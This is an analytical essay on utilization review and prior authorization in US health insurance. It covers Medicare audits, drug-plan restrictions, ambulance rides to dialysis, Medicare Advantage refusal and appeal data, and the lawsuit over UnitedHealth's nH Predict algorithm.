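Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues published the trial's results in *Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (1995). *Strategies for utilisation management of hospital services* (Doshmangir, Khabiri and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial compared 3,702 people under real review with 3,743 under sham review over eight months. Doshmangir and colleagues call it a case-control study, but that term normally describes research that starts with patients who have had different outcomes and looks back for the cause, whereas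 these groups differed in the kind of review they received.

Comparing real review with sham review deals with several problems in the earlier studies. Both groups belonged to the same plan in the same city, so the general move to outpatient care should have affected them about equally. Neither group consisted of employers who had chosen to buy review. If the sham required the same calls and forms, their inconvenience can't explain a difference between the groups.

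The real program combined telephone review with second opinions, discharge planning and case management, in which a nurse or other coordinator arranges care for patients with complicated or expensive illnesses. Because the trial tested these services together, it could not isolate the effect of telephone review.

Which services the researchers counted also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues list several changes that review aims for, including surgery without an overnight stay, tests before admission, home care in place of a longer stay, and outpatient treatment for psychiatric disorders or substance abuse. Each reduces hospital use, but the patient still receives some form of treatment. A fall in the number of procedures would therefore be better evidence than a fall in hospital use that review had prevented unneeded procedures.

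If doctors believed that the sham review was real, the trial could not detect the sentinel effect. They would have been equally cautious with both groups, and any difference in care would come from what the reviewers and consultants did. Suppose doctors would admit 100 patients with no review, 90 if they only expected review, and 87 under real review. Real review would then prevent 13 admissions, but the trial would show a difference of only three.

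Doctors who treated members of both groups could have learned from real refusals and changed how they treated all their patients, which would have narrowed the gap further. Even if the two groups had used the same amount of care, review might still have been reducing admissions in both.

For the plan, though, the practical question is how much it gains by paying people to judge each case once doctors already expect review. In the invented example, the plan could approve every request and still prevent ten of the 13 admissions that real review avoided, at least for a while. Doctors would eventually notice that requests were never refused, as those in New Jersey may have done in 1963. An eight-month trial might be long enough for some doctors to become suspicious, but those who still had patients under real review would have continued to meet objections.

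### Medicare's audits after payment

Measuring the sentinel effect requires doctors or hospitals that expect different amounts of scrutiny. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found such differences in Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor program, in which four private firms audit claims Medicare has already paid.

Medicare generally pays a hospital the same amount for a given type of admission however long the patient stays, which makes short stays especially profitable. In 2011, it told the firms to start looking for unneeded admissions. An algorithm picked out suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder usually then read the records. The auditors decided that Medicare had paid too much in 37 percent of that year's reviews. The firms kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they corrected, which gave them a financial interest in finding errors.

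Each firm covered a different part of the country, and some audited much more than others. One Oklahoma hospital had an audit rate of 1.44 percent, while hospitals within 100 miles across the Kansas border averaged 5.42 percent. Shi used difference-in-differences to compare neighboring hospitals like these before and after 2011. A firm might have targeted hospitals whose admissions were already changing, so she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

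For every additional admission per hundred that auditors examined in 2011, admissions were 1.9 percent lower by 2012. Admissions fell by nearly twice the number of extra audits, and most audits didn't result in a demand for money, so hospitals must have changed which patients they admitted. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays did not clearly fall. Averaged over 2011 to 2015, the reduction in total admissions was 1.5 percent and not statistically significant.

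Shi estimated that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits, depending on how much of the reclaimed money it later returned to hospitals that agreed to drop their appeals. At the lower figure, 89 percent of the savings came from admissions that never took place. This is much stronger evidence for a sentinel effect than the Massachusetts evaluation, because Shi compared hospitals under different amounts of scrutiny instead of attributing any otherwise unexplained change to surgeons' caution.

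The return looks less impressive after including the hospitals' costs. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance.

| Effect by 2015 of auditing one more percent of a hospital's 2011 admissions | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare's savings | $2,080,000 |
| Medicare's cost of auditing | $88,000 |
| The hospital's compliance cost | $455,000 |

Medicare saved about $24 for each dollar it spent, but only about $3.80 for each dollar that it and the hospital spent together. That is still a good return for Medicare. The return for society as a whole is probably lower, because much of what Medicare saved on a very profitable stay was income that the hospital lost.

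Hospitals incurred most of the compliance cost in a single year, when their administrative spending rose 1.5 percent for each additional percentage point of auditing. Some bought software that compares a patient's records with the payer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient. The software could explain why admissions stayed low after Medicare cut back the audits in 2014. Hospitals also had reason to remain careful, because auditors could review claims from the previous three years and Medicare had described the pause as temporary.

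To look for harm to patients, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. Auditors could no longer question the need for a stay if the patient's time in the hospital spanned two midnights, counting from arrival at the emergency department. Someone who arrived at 11 p.m. was more likely to be exempt than someone who arrived at 1 a.m., even if both were equally ill. Shi compared Florida patients who arrived within three hours of midnight, before and after the rule.

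After the rule began, admissions fell by 0.7 percentage points among patients who arrived after midnight, relative to those who arrived before. The patients who arrived after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Among moderately ill patients, the group whose care changed most, admissions fell by as much as a quarter and return visits did not rise.

Return visits are an incomplete measure of health because they miss patients who die at home or live with untreated pain. Shi's wider comparison of hospitals also found no increase in deaths within 30 days, though she treats that result as only suggestive because of problems in the emergency-visit data.

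The patients whom hospitals avoided admitting still seem to have received a good deal of care, but billed as observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care. The share of patients kept under observation rose by the same 0.7 percentage points, and the share sent straight home did not change. The patients whose admissions were avoided did no worse, which is reassuring, but this is weak evidence of how patients would fare if hospitals sent them home.

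## Prior authorization of drugs and ambulance rides in Medicare

Medicare's auditors questioned hospital care that patients had already received. Under prior authorization, the payer decides before the patient receives care, so a denial can leave the patient without it. Economists have isolated the effect of prior authorization in two parts of Medicare. For prescription drugs, a lottery assigns low-income patients to insurance plans with different approval requirements. For repeated ambulance rides, mostly to dialysis, Medicare introduced the requirement in some states but not others.

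### A lottery among drug plans

Private insurers run Medicare's drug coverage, known as Part D, and each plan chooses which drugs to cover and which of those require prior authorization. To get approval, the doctor's office fills in a form about the patient's condition and the other drugs she has tried, and attaches her records. A decision usually takes one to five working days. Without approval, the patient has to pay the full price.

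Comparing patients in strict and lenient plans would normally be misleading, because people avoid plans that restrict the drugs they take. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* by studying patients whose incomes are low enough to qualify for a drug-cost subsidy. If such a patient's plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, and she doesn't choose another, Medicare randomly assigns her to a plan in her region that the subsidy fully covers.

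Suppose Greta Harrison was in this position in New York in 2009 and her doctor prescribed Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Of the nine plans she could have been assigned, four covered Lipitor without restrictions, two required prior authorization and three didn't cover it. Whether her doctor had to fill in a form would have depended on which plan she was randomly assigned, not on how ill she was or how much she wanted the drug.

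About 91 percent of patients ended up in the plan Medicare assigned them. Brot and colleagues compared patients by assigned plan, so the few who chose a different one could not bias the result. These patients also pay almost nothing for any covered drug, which rules out price as an explanation.

A study of records from 2007 to 2015 found that prior authorization reduced the share of patients who took a restricted drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the deterred patients took another drug of the same type, and the rest took none. Spending on the restricted drug fell by 21.9 percent, and spending on substitutes offset only 13.5 percent of that saving because they were much cheaper.

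Insurers probably refused few of the prescriptions that prior authorization prevented. Brot and colleagues had no data on requests, so they used a rejection rate of 4 percent, within the range of 1.5 to 15 percent estimated in earlier research. Of every 100 patients who would have taken a drug without the restriction, 73 took it with the restriction. At a 4 percent rejection rate, and with one request per patient, doctors would have made about 76 requests and insurers would have refused three. The other 24 patients would have had no request. Even at a 15 percent rejection rate, this would be true of more than half of the 27 patients who didn't take the drug.

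Some doctors presumably expected a refusal or were happy to prescribe something cheaper. But many patients learn about the restriction only at the pharmacy. In a 2020 industry survey, 83 percent of prior authorization requests began after a patient had tried to fill the prescription. Brot and colleagues suspect that some of the people who took no drug never went back to their doctor.

These restrictions mainly address a problem similar to the one Pauly described for marginal operations. Because insurance pays, a patient may accept an expensive drug that is only slightly better for her than a cheap one. Induced demand is less of a concern because the doctor usually earns nothing when a pharmacy sells the drug.

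### What the forgone drugs were worth

Prior authorization saved about $96 per patient per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending. Brot and colleagues put the paperwork at about $10, counting the time of both doctors and insurers, which left a net saving of $86. (They assumed $22.48 per request. With their count of 0.299 restricted drugs per patient, that gives about $7 instead of $10, so one of the published inputs may be wrong, but the difference hardly affects the result.)

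Insurers achieved these savings by being selective about which drugs they restricted. In 2015, the restrictions covered fewer than 4 percent of prescriptions but a fifth of drug spending. When the researchers simulated restricting every drug, the added paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved, and 91 percent of the newly deterred patients took no substitute. The researchers give generic aspirin as an example of a drug not to restrict, which is cheap and widely used, and often has no alternative that patients would take.

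The $86 does not include what patients lost. To estimate that loss, Brot and colleagues studied 29,733 people who had just joined the low-income program. Their cost per prescription for these drugs fell by $192 on average, and they became 18 percent more likely to use a given drug. The researchers used this response to estimate how much patients would be willing to pay. They found that prior authorization deterred as many people as a charge of about $441 per prescription would have.

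The researchers couldn't tell which patients prior authorization deterred, so they calculated the loss under different assumptions. The last column below shows the $86 minus that loss.

| Patients who went without the drug | Value of forgone drugs, per patient per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Those who valued it least | $56 | $31 gain |
| A random selection | $207 | $120 loss |
| Those who valued it most | $358 | $272 loss |

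On these figures, the policy yields a net gain only if screening is very good. The gain disappears once the loss to patients is a fifth of the way from the value in the first row to the value in the second.

Other assumptions raise or lower the estimate. When Brot and colleagues estimated demand separately for each type of drug, the forgone drugs were worth only $19 in the first case and $70 in the second, a net gain in both, although these estimates were very imprecise. They also inferred the drugs' value from doctors' behavior. If a doctor who won't do $22 of paperwork is weighing it fairly against the patient's benefit, the patients lost less than $5 a year. That is a strong assumption, because doctors may skip the paperwork simply because they are busy.

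On the other hand, poor people can't offer much for a drug however badly they need it. If the drugs were worth 1.55 times what patients would pay, even the best case would only break even. Part of the $96 is also the manufacturer's lost profit, which isn't a saving to society. If the pills cost nothing to make, society saves only the cost of raising the taxes to pay for them. That saving comes to $18 to $38 after paperwork costs, and every row of the table becomes a loss.

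In a January 2023 version of the paper, Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues suggested that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs. They left the question open in the 2024 version.

Data on patients' health were inconclusive. The researchers estimated how a patient's risk of dying within the year would change if her plan restricted every drug she had been taking. The results were consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall to a 14 percent rise.

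### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Medicare paid $7.7 billion for 37.5 million nonemergency ambulance trips to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017, according to *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025). That is about $205 a ride. A patient who rode to and from dialysis three times a week would have cost Medicare about $64,000 a year.

Medicare covers these rides only if the patient's condition makes other transport unsafe. The clearest case is someone who can't get out of bed without help and can't walk or sit in a wheelchair. Many passengers weren't in this condition, and Moist (2026), in *Ambulance Taxis*, compares their rides to taxi rides at Medicare's expense. Dialysis staff and ambulance companies later said that some companies had waited at clinics to recruit patients who clearly didn't need an ambulance.

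In December 2014, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the successor to HCFA, began requiring prior authorization for repeated ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. It added five more states and the District of Columbia in January 2016. The ambulance company sent the patient's documents to a Medicare contractor. The contractor checked that they were complete, and then a nurse judged whether the patient met the medical rule. If a company didn't ask for approval, the contractor reviewed its claims for that patient before paying them. The medical rule didn't change, and according to one contractor, companies should have had the documents all along.

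*Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021), the official evaluation, used difference-in-differences to compare these places with 13 other states through 2019. It covered patients with kidney failure or severe pressure ulcers, who accounted for more than 85 percent of the claims. Their use of the rides fell by 72 percent relative to the comparison states, and Medicare spent $746 million less on the rides. Use dropped as soon as the requirement began but did not change in the comparison states at that time, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

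The savings don't seem to have reappeared as hospital bills. Medicare's total spending on these patients fell by $381 per patient per quarter, more than the $281 it saved on rides. (It did rise by 1 percent for patients who had pressure ulcers but not kidney failure, which the evaluators thought might have other causes.)

Contractors turned down many of the first requests. The share of claims they denied rose immediately but returned to its earlier level within two years, as companies learned what the contractors would accept and made fewer requests for patients who didn't qualify. Other companies closed or stopped billing Medicare. In the first three states, the number of suppliers fell by 45 percent, mostly in the first year, and the small companies that depended on these rides were the most likely to leave.

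Other states will probably save less than the first three, which CMS chose because they used so many of these rides. Savings in those three states were $481 per patient per quarter, compared with $112 in the places that joined in 2016. CMS's chief actuary still certified in March 2018 that a national program would save money, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*. CMS announced the national expansion in September 2020 but delayed it because of the pandemic.

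### Health and missed dialysis

Asher and colleagues found no increase in deaths, emergency department visits or unplanned hospital admissions. Visits and admissions fell by 3 to 4 percent, which the evaluators attributed to chance or to differences between the two groups of states. Differences that can produce a small false improvement could also hide some harm.

Only about 3 percent of the patients in the study stopped using the rides in a typical quarter, so harm to them could easily fail to show up in averages over the whole group. If one in a hundred of them had died each quarter because they stopped, the whole group's quarterly death rate would have risen from 5.5 to about 5.53 percent, probably too little for the evaluation to detect.

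The results for dialysis are less reassuring. In the evaluation's final report, the share of kidney patients who had any scheduled dialysis in a quarter fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 54.3 percent, and the share who had emergency dialysis rose by 0.5 points, from 2.3 percent. CMS had summarized an earlier stage of the evaluation as showing no effect on access to dialysis.

The increase in emergency dialysis is small for the whole group but could be large for the people who lost their rides. Roughly 35 in every 1,000 kidney patients stopped using the rides in a typical quarter, and about five more in 1,000 had emergency dialysis. If all five had lost their rides, about one in seven of those who lost rides needed emergency dialysis because of it.

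But prior authorization may not have caused the increase. If it had, the first three states should have had the bigger problem with dialysis, because they lost far more rides. Instead, scheduled dialysis showed a clear drop only in the places that joined in 2016, and emergency dialysis also rose slightly more there. Hospital admissions for complications of kidney failure fell in both groups.

People who worked with the patients were more worried. In the places that joined in 2016, 64 percent of the ambulance companies, physicians and facility staff who answered a survey said that at least one of their patients had delayed or canceled treatment after a refusal. This figure may overstate the problem, since one patient was enough to count and the ambulance companies had lost business. But patients also told interviewers that they sometimes learned of a refusal just before an appointment and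 had to cancel it or rush to find another ride.

### Prior authorization and prosecution

The government had also tried to stop these rides by taking ambulance companies to court. Eliason and colleagues compared the two approaches, relying on the different times at which lawsuits and the new requirement reached different parts of the country. In a 2021 version of the study, they concluded that administrative action had a much larger impact than targeted criminal enforcement.

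A lawsuit usually deals with one company, after Medicare has already paid for the rides. If that company closes, another can take on its patients. Prior authorization applied to every company in a state at once and stopped payments before Medicare made them. Leder-Luis, who coauthored the ambulance study, argues in *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026) that civil suits work better against large firms such as hospitals and drug companies, because the government can recover money from them and deter others.

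Eliason and colleagues also found no change in patients' health, which they took as a sign that most of the rides weren't medically necessary. This is reasonable, but many patients still needed help getting to dialysis and turned to relatives, taxis or services such as Uber, none of which Medicare pays for.

### Why the ambulance rides suited review

Ambulance rides are an unusually good target for prior authorization. A nurse reading a file can often tell whether a patient is able to sit in a wheelchair, which is easier than judging whether a patient needs gallbladder surgery. Even so, many physicians and ambulance companies called the coverage rule unclear or too narrow. Abuse was also common. In the first three states to use prior authorization, 83 percent of the ambulance companies that answered the survey agreed that fraud had been a significant problem in their industry.

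The third advantage was that many patients had a cheaper alternative to an ambulance. Medicare paid about $410 for a round trip by ambulance, while patients said they paid between $2 and $20 for car-sharing or county transport. A wrongful refusal therefore did little harm to patients who could travel by car, though it could be disastrous for those who couldn't leave their beds. Switching to cheaper transport also shifted the cost from Medicare to patients. At $20 a trip, three trips a week come to $3,120 a year, and several patients said they were already struggling to pay for rent and medicine.

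The ambulance results are also weak evidence about induced demand. A patient who can walk to a car knows that she doesn't need a stretcher, and may accept the ride because it is free and reliable. Having an expert's knowledge wouldn't change her mind. Review clearly reduced rides that Medicare's rules didn't cover, but the patients mostly hadn't been misled about needing them.

### Who gets past the paperwork

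Critics of prior authorization object that paperwork deters people who need a service along with those who don't. Economists reply, following a 1982 paper by Nichols and Zeckhauser, that a hurdle can be useful if the people who need the service most are also the most likely to clear it. A doctor might spend half an hour on a form for a patient who will be in pain without the drug, but not for one who would do just as well on a cheaper pill. The insurer then learns something about need from the doctor's willingness to fill out the form, as well as from what is on it.

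The evidence is mixed on whether prior authorization of drugs mainly prevents unneeded use. Restrictions had a smaller effect on patients who had taken the drug the year before and presumably knew whether it helped them. The effect was also smaller for drug types that the researchers expected to be especially beneficial, such as those for diabetes, heart disease and depression. Patients with many chronic illnesses were more likely than healthy patients to lose the restricted drug, but most of them switched to another. Among patients who were deterred, 79 percent of those with at least five chronic conditions took a substitute, compared with 38 percent of those with none.

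But use of the drugs also fell more among older and non-white patients, and Brot and colleagues had no evidence that these groups needed them less. The restrictions also did not clearly spare drugs that Britain's health service recommends as good value.

The ambulance evaluation allows a similar test, because people with severe pressure ulcers are more likely to be confined to bed.

| Patients | Used the rides in a quarter before review | Fall in percentage points | Share of earlier use lost |
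|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure only | 4% | 3.2 | More than three-quarters |
| Kidney failure and pressure ulcers | 24% | About 11 | Almost half |
| Pressure ulcers only | 1% | 0.3 | Almost a third |

Patients with pressure ulcers kept more of their rides, which is consistent with the reply. But rides fell by a similar amount among patients who received nursing or other care at home, which usually requires being housebound. The evaluators suspected that home care was a poor indicator of who needed an ambulance. They may be right, but that leaves the result for patients with pressure ulcers as the main evidence that people who needed the rides kept them.

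The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Before the program, patients in the affected states used these rides about 30 percent more than patients in the comparison states. After a 72 percent fall, their rate was little more than a third of that in the comparison states, so the program removed much more than their excess. The comparison states may also have had a lot of abuse. In one of them, Texas, CMS had stopped new ambulance companies around Houston from joining Medicare because of fraud. But if abuse there and in the other comparison states was modest, some patients who met the rule must have lost their rides too.

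How well a hurdle screens probably depends on who has to clear it. Brot and colleagues note that hurdles for patients, such as complicated applications for benefits, have tended to keep out people who would gain a lot. Hurdles for providers have screened better. An ambulance company had good reason to complete the paperwork for every patient who qualified, since one patient could be worth $64,000 a year. But the company needed records from physicians, who gained nothing by supplying them, and a large majority of companies reported trouble getting them.

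A doctor who prescribes a drug is more like those physicians than like the ambulance company. She does the work of requesting authorization, but the insurer keeps any savings, and the patient bears the loss if she doesn't make the request. In a 2017 American Medical Association survey, 34 percent of physicians had at least one employee who worked only on prior authorization. Patients at practices with such staff may get their drugs more easily than equally sick patients elsewhere.

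The association has discussed letting doctors bill insurers for the time they spend on prior authorization. This would be fairer to doctors and would probably help patients whose doctors are short of staff. It would also remove much of the burden that discourages requests, so insurers would have to rely on the patient information in the form, which may be enough. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy by Gandhi and Shi, who found that most of the benefit of screening came from monitoring rather than the burden of paperwork. If the same is true of drugs, insurers could get most of the benefit by reading patients' electronic records instead of requiring forms.

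## Refusals and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, such as repeated ambulance rides. In Medicare Advantage, its privately run alternative, 99 percent of members need approval for at least some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, regardless of how much care the member uses. The insurer must cover everything traditional Medicare covers but keeps what it doesn't spend.

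Suppose Greta Harrison belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan when her surgeon recommends removing her gallbladder. The surgeon earns a fee if she has the operation, and the insurer saves money if she doesn't. The insurer's reviewer may protect her from an unnecessary operation, but he also has a motive to refuse a necessary one. If he refuses, she can't judge his decision any better than she could judge the surgeon's recommendation.

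### What the appeal figures imply

In 2024, the latest year with complete counts, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

Multiplying the last two figures shows that insurers fully or partly reversed about 9.3 percent of all refusals, or roughly 380,000. Some of these refusals may not have been wrongful. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer could have followed its rules both times.

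Applying the 80.7 percent reversal rate to refusals that nobody appealed would be a bigger mistake. A doctor is more likely to appeal when she thinks the case is strong, and a patient who suspects that the insurer was right may not appeal. Other patients have strong cases but are too ill to pursue them. Even if every reversal corrected a wrongful refusal and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the wrongful share of all refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent.

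Refusal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers, because some require approval much more often than others. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

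UnitedHealth refused three times the share of requests that Elevance did, but the two insurers issued about the same number of refusals per member. Centene issued nearly three times as many per member, and it reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

### The Inspector General's sample

Finding out how many refusals are wrong requires examining a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined such a sample. OIG randomly selected 250 refused requests for prior authorization from all those that 15 of the largest insurers, covering nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members, refused in the first week of June 2019. Three of the 250 turned out to be ineligible for the review.

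Experts in medical billing compared each request with the rules the insurer cited. If the case depended on medical need, a physician read the records. The office counted such a refusal as wrong only if a panel of three physicians agreed that the patient needed the service and a billing expert found that it met Medicare's coverage rules.

By this standard, 13.3 percent of the refusals were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3 percent). That is about 1,630 refusals in one week, or 85,000 a year at the same pace.

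The method favored the insurers in one respect. If the first physician thought the service was unnecessary, HHS OIG accepted the refusal, usually without consulting the panel. But the estimate may include refusals that the government allowed at the time. Insurers could add their own clinical criteria as long as these didn't contradict Medicare's, and the guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to tell whether some of these criteria were acceptable.

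One insurer refused to cover a $112 walker for a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such limit. Another wanted an X-ray before it would approve an MRI of an injured hand, even though the physicians on the panel said an X-ray could miss damage to muscles and ligaments. Other insurers asked for records that were already in the file. Some of these mistakes look more like carelessness than a strategy to save money, but insurers have less reason to prevent mistakes they profit from.

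The sample also shows that appeals data can greatly overstate how many refusals are wrong. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that patients appealed. If that rate held for every refusal, more than 800 in 1,000 would be wrong. The Inspector General estimated that 133 in 1,000 were wrong, and insurers had reversed only 28 of those within three months.

Many of the successful appeals may not have involved wrongful refusals. In 2018, insurers reversed about 5.7 percent of their refusals after an appeal. That is twice the share of refusals in the Inspector General's sample, 2.8 percent, that were reversed and involved requests that met Medicare's rules. The comparison is rough because the years differ, some reversals take more than three months, and the confidence interval for the 2.8 percent extends up to 5.7.

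Insurers refused 5 percent of requests in 2018. If 13.3 percent of those refusals were wrong, insurers wrongly refused about 0.7 percent of all requests. That is well below the 2 percent in the hypothetical surgical program at the start, but Medicare Advantage handles so many requests that even a small rate affects many people. If the same share of refusals was wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 545,000 requests that year.

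### Care after a hospital stay

Much more money is at stake when a patient leaves the hospital but isn't ready to go home. In 2018, traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing or therapy after hospital care, and $3,089 for a course of care at home.

PALTmed, an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care, summarizes HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) in *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). According to the summary, 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024, with individual rates from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients or providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals,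 or about 17 percent of all refusals.

Missing documents could explain some of these reversals. But an insurer that reverses 19 out of 20 appealed refusals is probably refusing many requests without reading them carefully or asking for the documents it needs.

Reversals were much less common for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), whose members benefit when insurers approve more care, insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers. Even among patients who appeal, an average across all services would be a poor guide to the reversal rate for any one service.

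Appeals also do little to stop insurers from profiting from careless refusals. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 nursing-facility stays and pays for home care instead, saving about $8,500 each time at the 2018 prices. If patients appeal at the rate seen in 2024, the insurer reverses 17 refusals and keeps the savings on the other 83, about $706,000, whether or not those patients needed the facility.

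The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a majority staff report on such refusals in October 2024. The report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using its subsidiary naviHealth and a program called nH Predict in 2019, according to the summary in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The program may not have caused the increase, because UnitedHealth could have changed its staff or criteria at the same time.

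### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care she will need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year more, until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program to refuse care.

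News and social media posts about the suit often say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but it also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 refusals that weren't appealed might include thousands of wrongful ones or very few.

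UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, its subsidiary Optum said the program helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, while coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and employees who missed that target risked discipline. If so, the program could largely determine the length of a stay even though an employee made the formal decision.

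The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs mainly have to show that the company broke this promise. It could have done so even if every refusal was medically correct, so a victory on this claim wouldn't establish how often the program is wrong. One measure of damages in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) is the amount members overpaid in premiums for a review they didn't get.

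In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the program, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to test its accuracy. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the program to make coverage decisions.

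Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip. On September 1, she let UnitedHealth amend its answer, moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth sought the amendment to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

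Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna is being sued over a different system, which its doctors allegedly used to refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a doctor signed each refusal without time to read the file.

### The burden on doctors and the insurers' reply

The American Medical Association argues in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that refusals and delays harm patients. For many years, its surveys have also reported heavy paperwork. The association has a stake in the issue because its members do this paperwork without extra pay and can lose income when an insurer refuses coverage. A doctor's impression that a delay hurt a patient also can't show what would have happened without it.

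The paperwork is expensive even by an estimate that doesn't rely on those surveys. If each request cost $22.48, the figure Brot and colleagues assumed for drugs, the requests made in 2024 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or $36 per member. Requests for surgery or a nursing facility may take longer, and appeals would add to the total.

The Inspector General's cases provide some independent evidence of harm from delays. A patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks, while her provider appealed, for a CT scan that doctors needed to determine how far the cancer had spread. The panel found that the original request had contained enough information. But the office did not follow the patients' health, so its sample can't be used to estimate how much harm wrongful refusals cause on average.

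The insurers' main reply is that they approve nearly all requests. Their trade association, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), called the Inspector General's report misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. That rate means wrongful refusals could make up at most about 5 percent of requests. But it doesn't show that the refusals were right, and it leaves out patients whose doctors never made a request because of the paperwork. In the drug plans, those patients seemed to far outnumber refusals.

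CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, made a similar claim in California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*, saying that it approves more than 95 percent of eligible requests within 24 hours. But it refused more than 10 percent of its Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, so the 95 percent figure must exclude some requests as ineligible or include requests from its other insurance plans.

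Traditional Medicare, which has no profits to protect, refused a larger share of requests than Medicare Advantage insurers did in 2024, 22.9 percent. Insurers could also cite this in their defense, but traditional Medicare reviews only a few services, many of which it chose because of past overuse. It also reversed a smaller share of its refusals than insurers did. In 2022 it reversed fewer than 2 percent, because patients and providers appealed only 6.4 percent of refusals and won 28.7 percent of those appeals.

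### Remedies

A federal rule for coverage from 2024 addresses one of the main causes the Inspector General found. Medicare Advantage insurers must now use traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and can add their own only where Medicare's are incomplete. This would make it harder for an insurer to justify refusing a walker to someone who already has a cane. Insurers refused 7.7 percent of requests in the rule's first year, up from 6.4 percent the year before. The increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because these figures include correct refusals and the rate had been 7.4 percent in 2022.

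Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days instead of 14 to decide a standard request. This should shorten some harmful delays, but hurried reviewers may also refuse incomplete requests instead of asking for the missing documents. Clear reasons for a refusal would help the doctor decide whether to send another document or dispute the insurer's judgement. Bills in Congress would require insurers to put their clinical criteria in writing.

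Patients can already get an outside review if an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal. The independent contractor that examines the case doesn't profit from refusing, but it reviews few refusals. In 2024, only about 2 percent of all refusals were appealed and upheld. The rest were either reversed or never appealed. Some lawmakers want to penalize insurers whose refusals are reversed too often. This would give insurers a reason to refuse more carefully, but also a reason to uphold bad refusals on appeal, unless the penalty also counted the contractor's reversals.

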